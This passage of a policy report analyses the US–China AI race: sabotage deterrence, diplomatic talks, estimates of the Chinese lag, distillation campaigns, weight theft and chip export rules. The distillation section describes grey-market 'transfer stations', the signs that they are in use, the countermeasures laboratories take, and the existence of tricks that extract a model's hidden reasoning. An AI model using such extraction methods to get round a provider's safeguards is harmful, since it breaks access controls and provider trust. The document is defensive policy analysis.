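Rendall and colleagues are not sure it could. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so bombing data centres could start a nuclear war. They find it hard to imagine either country taking that risk over research that looks harmless, especially if officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

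Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An intelligence explosion that everyone could see might change leaders' minds about taking such a risk. Their threat of war would then be most believable when they had the least time to correct a mistake.

Agreements and threats could also reinforce each other. Without an agreement, a country has to guess which projects might provoke an attack, and its rival may mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. An agreed limit would make it clearer which projects are allowed, and the possibility of sabotage would give both countries another reason to respect that limit.

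### Amodei's proposal and the talks with China

Amodei made his call for a slowdown in an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators does not slow progress, but they could later check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. Coordination is harder, and at the end of November OpenAI was still only proposing that companies agree on limits.

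Trump replied within days that a smart president was all the country needed to control AI. His administration has preferred self-regulation, through an accord that leading companies signed at the end of September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to oversee the teams should meet by 31 January 2027. These measures don't limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

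At about the same time, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The announcements followed Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name can mislead, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

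Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could use the incident channel, they would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

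On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could be useful even without a treaty, since inspectors would eventually need tests that both countries trusted.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement.

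China's account was vaguer. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

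If the promise holds, it could make a war caused by machine error less likely, but it does nothing to slow the race. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told reporters that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and AsiaOne quotes him as saying he expected the proper chip restrictions to be in place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

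Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He told a panel, in remarks reported by VOA, that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In the Roussel model, a follower that close is also the most likely to be drawn into a forced race.

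Some Americans want to go much further. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control of AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

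James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute argues that banning superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that he pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence.

If he means a pause by the United States alone, he is often right in the Roussel model. When the countries are equal and W and C are both 1, a country that pauses while its rival races gets 0.06, compared with 0.28 if it races too. Much of the case for restraint therefore depends on a mutual agreement, which would give China the lead only if China cheated undetected.

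A country with a large lead is better placed to pause alone. At a gap of 0.3, pausing while its rival races lowers its chance of winning from 95 to 82 per cent. With W and C both set to 1, its payoff still rises from 0.66 to 0.79, because it avoids most of the danger. But the model applies the same penalty to every pause, however long it lasts.

Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using. A pause in training more powerful systems would not necessarily weaken that defence immediately, since the laboratories could keep using existing models to find and fix software flaws. The pause would become harder to justify if Chinese models overtook the American ones.

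The hardest case is one in which China races whatever the United States does and takes fewer precautions. American restraint would then leave the outcome to the less careful country, and everyone would suffer if China lost control of its AI. Racing would only partly help, because it would add a second hurried developer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, so they think Washington still has a chance to avoid this case.

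They also suggest cooperation that would not require the United States to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share solutions to the alignment problem with China in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

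However, shared safety methods could make racing more tempting. Suppose they cut the risk of catastrophe from racing from 15 to 5 per cent without slowing anyone down. For equal countries at W = 1, a mutual pause could then hold only if C were at least about 6.8, instead of 1.59. But if the countries raced anyway, catastrophe would be only a third as likely, which probably outweighs the weaker incentive to pause.

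## How far behind the frontier Chinese models are

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other figures from that year sound much smaller, such as a 2.7 per cent gap, and one report in late November warned of a nine-month lag. The figures differ mainly because researchers measured different things.

### Matching dates on one index

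Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of daily lags since 2023. For each day, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. The lag is the time between those two days. Models within one index point of each other count as equal.

The longest lag was the 14 months Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

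Under this method, the lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. A single measurement therefore depends a lot on how recently a Chinese laboratory released a better model.

The measured lag can also depend on tiny differences in score. In the December data, o3 had 146.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6. When Epoch AI recalculated its index in 2026, they had 147.3 and 146.5. The new scores are less than a point apart, so under the one-point rule the models would count as equal, and the mid-December lag would fall from eight months to about four, though neither model had changed. The average over several years is much more reliable than any one reading.

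### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. It uses the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task is then 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

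In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results made the model look roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules for chips, so it has a stake in the outcome. But it committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to choose tests that favour American models.

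CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the two models had similar overall ability. Z.ai placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

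A fall in the lag from eight months to six between April and June is too small to establish a trend, since each figure is based on one model and has a margin of error. An earlier CAISI test does not establish one either, because it gives only a minimum lag. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was worse at software and hacking tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old, so the lag on those tasks was longer than that.

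### Hacking ability

GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking, where CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, a model just over four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

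UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months behind the frontier. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability also has a wide margin of error, because it is based on a single benchmark.

A model's average success rate can understate the danger it poses, even if the model trails the frontier. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

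### How "eight months" and "2.7 per cent" can both be right

Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, weeks before CAISI measured an eight-month Chinese lag. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) took the Stanford report to suggest that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. It also quoted former White House AI czar David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months.

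The capability gap is the percentage by which a model scores below the leading model, and the lag is how many months behind it is. The faster the leading score rises, the shorter the lag for a given gap. If the leading score rises by 4 per cent a year, a model that scores 2.7 per cent below it is about eight months behind.

The percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. Stanford has compared countries using ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. As in chess, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A rating of 1,500 is 2.7 per cent higher than one of 1,460. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same 40-point difference would be only 1.6 per cent, but the higher-rated model would still win about 56 per cent of the votes.

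CAISI uses a similar scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 has a 90 per cent chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a 39 per cent chance.

The choice of test matters just as much, as some of CAISI's results for these two models show.

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
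|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

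Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so their similar scores don't show that China has caught up. *Bloomberg Businessweek* had a similar result when it asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), most of the sites worked perfectly, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08. The website test is also weak evidence of which country is closer to superintelligence.

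*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. China may have been catching up, but the gap would also shrink if the leading models were running out of questions to get wrong.

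In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed China months behind, while commentators have kept describing it as catching up. Qian thinks fear distorts the debate more than a lack of data does.

### Converting points into months

If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, the 8-point gap that Epoch AI estimated between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 equals about 6.4 months of progress. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, gives 5.6 to 8.8 months. Epoch AI's date-matching method gave only four months.

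Most of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model unless the closed one was clearly better. To test this, it recalculated its index many times using random samples of the test results, and the open-weight model had to come out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

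The rate of progress is another source of error. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by about 12 points. At that rate, 8 points takes about eight months. But the frontier jumps when a company releases a model, so dividing by a yearly average gives only an approximate lag.

The choice of index can change the answer even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post published soon after Kimi K3 came out, put the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind using Epoch AI's method. Artificial Analysis sets its index's weights by hand and gives 58 per cent to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, at which Kimi K3 is strong. Epoch AI's method estimates each test's difficulty from the results. The trend on the Artificial Analysis index gave a lag of 2.9 months,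 close to Graylin's unsourced figure of two to three months.

The blog's Epoch-style score was provisional and relied partly on results Moonshot published itself. Moonshot's 35 published tests included nothing on hacking and little serious mathematics.

All of these figures look back from a Chinese model to the American model it matches. Policymakers may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model, and a six-month lag today doesn't mean that China will get there in six months. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The corresponding backward-looking lag was only about six months. The forecast is less certain than a measurement because it assumes that Chinese progress stays on its earlier trend.

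### What the measurements leave out

Developers can tune a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on the test's questions. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because the developers of open-weight models work harder to improve public scores. This would make the true lag longer than four months.

Chinese laboratories are not the only ones that tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls mild tuning standard practice across the industry and says many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. The article still says GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of things than the leading American models. Tuning also can't explain every result, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did very badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public and so could have been used in training.

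Unreleased models are harder to account for. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not the final version. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates was about equally capable, wasn't released to the public until 9 June. Public release dates therefore make the American frontier appear to have reached that level three and a half months later than it did.

Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the true lag is longer than the lag between released models only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. That is plausible, since American companies do more safety testing, but nobody outside the companies can measure the difference. If American companies delayed their releases further, China would appear to catch up even if the true lag stayed the same.

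Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models usually resembles the gap between Chinese and American ones. But open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over nearly the same period. One likely reason is that some of the best open-weight models in those years were American, such as Meta's Llama.

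If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, comparisons based on open weights will make China look further behind than it is. Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Where the nine-month figure came from

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two months later, the same website's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Mozilla's range as three to six months and said the lag could grow to nine.

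The nine months is a projection of what might happen if American companies keep making distillation harder. The article combines it with three other reports, none of which it credits with the figure:

- Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is the only one of the three that measures a lag.
- Reuters reported delays at Chinese laboratories. Its story, carried by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed sources. They said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had missed its planned November release and might not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of that year.
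- Bloomberg reported that Asian data centres had computing capacity to spare after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. That is evidence about China's access to compute, and any effect on its models would come later.

Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag is about the same as its average estimate since 2023. It is longer than Mozilla's estimate, but the two organisations used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that the lag grew between September and November.

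Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between August and November, so scores from the two months can't be used to measure how much the gap between Chinese and American models changed. In August, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. In November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The new tests are presumably why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than Kimi K3. Some of the wider gap may be real, because American companies had just released much stronger models.

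The main estimates of the lag can be set side by side, though their methods differ.

| Period | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
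| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, using Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar lag of six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Both estimates may well rest on Epoch AI's index, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

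### What would show that catching up is getting harder

The clearest sign of a widening gap would be a series of Chinese flagship models, each further behind the frontier than the last, say by six months, then eight, then ten. The testers would have to use the same method each time and include private tests. The pattern should also appear at several laboratories, since one company might have a bad year.

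| What later measurements find | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Each new Chinese flagship is more months behind when it comes out | Catching up is getting harder |
| The lag stays the same, but the gap in points grows | American progress is speeding up |
| The lag grows between Chinese releases, then falls back | A release was late |
| Chinese models keep up on public tests but fall behind on private ones | The public tests hide a growing lag |
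| The gap widens just after an index changes its tests | The measurement has changed |

If Chinese flagship models come out less often, China can be further behind on average even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and each of its flagships came out five months behind the frontier. With a new flagship every six months, the lag would grow from five months to 11 before each release and average eight. With one every 12 months, which Moonshot reportedly fears if it loses all its overseas computing, the lag would grow from five months to 17 and average 11. In reality, other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases.

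Any effect of the new chip rules will probably appear in 2027. Kyle Chan says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that restrictions on remote computing would greatly affect the large training runs behind flagship models, while the measures against distillation would hurt some laboratories sooner.

scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index at 161 and expected a Chinese model to reach that level between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027. If none has done so by the end of June 2027, and Epoch AI has not rescaled the index in the meantime, Chinese progress will have slowed from its mid-2026 trend.

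## What makes copying a breakthrough fast or slow

To match Mythos Preview by June 2027, a Chinese laboratory would need training data, know-how and chips. It could collect an American model's outputs, steal its weights, read published research or hire experienced staff. For compute, it could buy chips from Huawei, rent data centres abroad or use smuggled chips. American laboratories and the US government tried to block several of these routes in the second half of 2026.

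### Why following takes less compute

The leader has to spend compute on ideas that fail. Suppose a final training run takes 10 units of compute, and the leader spent another 40 on experiments, most of which failed. A follower that knows which ideas worked might need only 10 units plus a few more to get the details right. To take the lead, the follower would have to run its own experiments, including ones that fail.

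Running a model takes compute for every answer, on top of the compute used to train it. A country could therefore match a rival's model and still lack the compute to offer it to hundreds of millions of people.

The compute needed to train a model to a given ability also falls over time as algorithms improve. The leader benefits from this too, and its training runs keep growing. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, they have grown by an average of 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Suppose better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. The leader's progress is then equivalent to a 12.6-fold increase in compute every year. If a follower knows the same algorithms but its largest training run always has R times less compute, its lag in years is ln R / ln 12.6.

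| Leader's compute advantage | Lag if the compute needed falls to a third each year | Lag if it falls to a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10.9 months | 7.4 months |
| 25 to 1 | 15.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 100 to 1 | 21.8 months | 14.8 months |

The first result is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured, but this is partly luck because the rate of algorithmic progress is an assumption. The general pattern is more reliable. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag even when both countries benefit from them, and each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds only about three months. A follower with far fewer chips can therefore stay fairly close if it learns the leader's methods and its own compute keeps growing.

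### Distillation

Developers build a model in two main stages. Pretraining gives it general abilities and takes an enormous amount of compute, while post-training refines how it performs particular tasks. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, which is why Chan told VOA that measures against distillation would be felt first.

A company that distils a model sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The most useful answers show their working, such as the reasoning behind a proof or the steps an AI agent took to repair a program. Without these answers, the company would have to hire experts to write examples or use its own compute to generate and check them.

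On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

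According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train its V3 and R1 models, and that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. They also disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

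#### What distillation cannot transfer

The Business Times reports that Anthropic said in September it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens. That is a lot of post-training data, but only 1 per cent of a 20-trillion-token pretraining set, which would not be an unusual size. A company that distils on this scale still has to pretrain a capable model of its own.

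A follower that uses distillation still has to work out its own architecture and training software, and find the chips to run the resulting model. Anthropic says distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls could make it less effective. A follower cannot distill abilities that the leader has not made available to customers.

Chinese laboratories can also use American models as research assistants, and Anthropic says they do. This may be harder to stop than a distillation campaign, which needs a huge number of requests. A researcher who asks Claude to fix training code looks much like any other programmer.

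#### How laboratories try to stop it

China-based companies often reach American models through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. These services buy premium subscriptions in bulk, spread requests among them and switch to another route when a laboratory blocks one. Help Net Security lists some signs of their use, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

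ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies advise laboratories to watch for suspicious accounts, share findings with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly change the answers they give to suspects so that the data is less useful. Laboratories could also shorten the model's reasoning or quietly send a suspect's requests to a weaker model. But a laboratory that wrongly suspects an honest customer would secretly give that customer a worse product. Chinese companies also check the answers they collect for tampering.

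Hiding the model's reasoning is a more general defence, since it works even against accounts that nobody suspects. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this defence. But a student model can still learn from final answers, and the agencies describe tricks for getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

These measures seem to be having some effect. One of Reuters' unnamed sources, quoted in The Business Times, said better safeguards had partly caused the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If that is true, one laboratory's defences mostly lead the follower to copy a competitor, and the lag will grow much only if all the leading laboratories are well protected.

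### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and generate as much training data as their chips allow. The developer can't hide the model's reasoning from them or cut off their access. Theft could therefore make distillation much easier, though the thief would still need a capable team to build the next model.

The files that store a model's weights are large but portable. A model with three trillion parameters, the reported size of GLM-5.5, would take up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in less than three days. If the laboratory limited outgoing data from its servers to one megabit per second, copying it would take about nine months. That limit would not stop an employee from carrying the files out on a hard drive.

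In their September summary, the agencies accuse the six companies of harvesting model outputs, but not of stealing weights. Theft could become more attractive as distillation gets harder, and one successful theft would matter more than blocking any number of accounts.

Export law does little against theft, because a thief would not apply for a licence. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of advanced models. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it, including the classification, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The withdrawal removed one legal basis for restricting exports of models.

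### Papers, open models and people

A research paper can save a follower months of failed experiments. Even a product launch helps, because it shows that something is possible and therefore worth spending money on. Open-weight models save more work, because a developer can inspect their architecture or train them further instead of starting from nothing. People who change jobs bring knowledge that is hard to write down, such as why a training run failed and how to rescue it.

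Nobody has a good measure of how much each of these contributes, but the compute model can be used to estimate roughly how much secrecy could slow a follower. If a follower with a five-to-one compute disadvantage learned every algorithmic improvement a year late, its lag would grow from 7.6 to 12.8 months. Widening the leader's compute advantage from five-to-one to 15-to-one would have the same effect.

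A breakthrough would be difficult to keep secret for a whole year. The AI Futures Project expected algorithms to leak, and American laboratories would have to stop publishing and keep departing employees from sharing what they know. Secrecy would also slow the laboratories' own research, since researchers make faster progress when they can read each other's work. Chinese laboratories publish a lot too, so a follower could keep learning from them even if every American laboratory stopped publishing.

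### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of American chips to China. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 chip, that would buy about 60,000 chips, or fewer after accounting for the rest of each server. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

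Renting was simpler because it was legal for years. The *Financial Times*, as cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. A Chinese company could not avoid the export controls by buying chips for its own foreign subsidiary. May guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed that such sales still needed a licence.

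#### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extends the controls to rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, so Moonshot cannot avoid it simply by renting in Europe, as it has reportedly tried to do.

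The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating in late 2025, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. McGuire describes H200s as similar to H100s but with faster memory.

The rule adds up the chips in data centres that are linked to share work. A company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be little use for pretraining, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but it could be enough for small experiments or answering customers' questions.

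Chinese companies could also try to get around the rule by hiding that they are the customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers go-betweens that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew about any prohibited use. This gives suppliers a reason to ask about those customers, but it won't catch a customer who lies convincingly.

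| How a Chinese company might get American compute | US rule in early December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips of the H200's class for use in China | Officials consider each application separately | Sales that both Washington and Beijing approve |
| Buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Licence required | Hidden ownership |
| Rent chips abroad | Licence required above about 750 H100s | Small or unlinked sites, disguised customers and approved exceptions |
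| Divert chips through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required for shipments there, with an exception for American companies that report them | Other countries, or false paperwork |

None of these rules is a complete ban. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. The bureau will also consider rental applications case by case. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. If officials approve most rental applications, the new rule may change little.

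Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. McGuire estimates that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo".

#### What happened to Z.ai and Moonshot

The timing suggests that the chip rules were not the original cause of GLM-5.5's delay, although some reports blame them. The model was due in November, and the new rule took effect only on the 19th. The Reuters source who partly blamed distillation safeguards expected the rule to lengthen the delay.

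Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, efficiency gains will have made up for some of the lost compute.

Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent computing capacity overseas. It reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up for a complete loss of access. The company now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

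### How much compute Huawei can make

Anthropic's 2026 policy paper says that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures come from the "aggressive" scenario in McGuire's December 2025 article, which assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's middle estimate, which is less favourable to Huawei, assumes half as many chips and puts the figures at under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

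McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company was expected to make by each chip's performance. Huawei's share falls even as its production doubles, because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them faster. He estimates that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

Epoch AI reached a similar result by a different method, adding up the memory that Huawei could get from each supplier. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's total is 880,000, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6 per cent.

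Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide only about 4 per cent as much total computing power. Sullivan's statement that China makes 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia is therefore plausible only as a comparison of computing power.

#### Memory is the bottleneck

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with memory, which has to supply data fast enough that the logic doesn't sit idle. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking layers of memory. China makes little of it, and the United States restricts its export.

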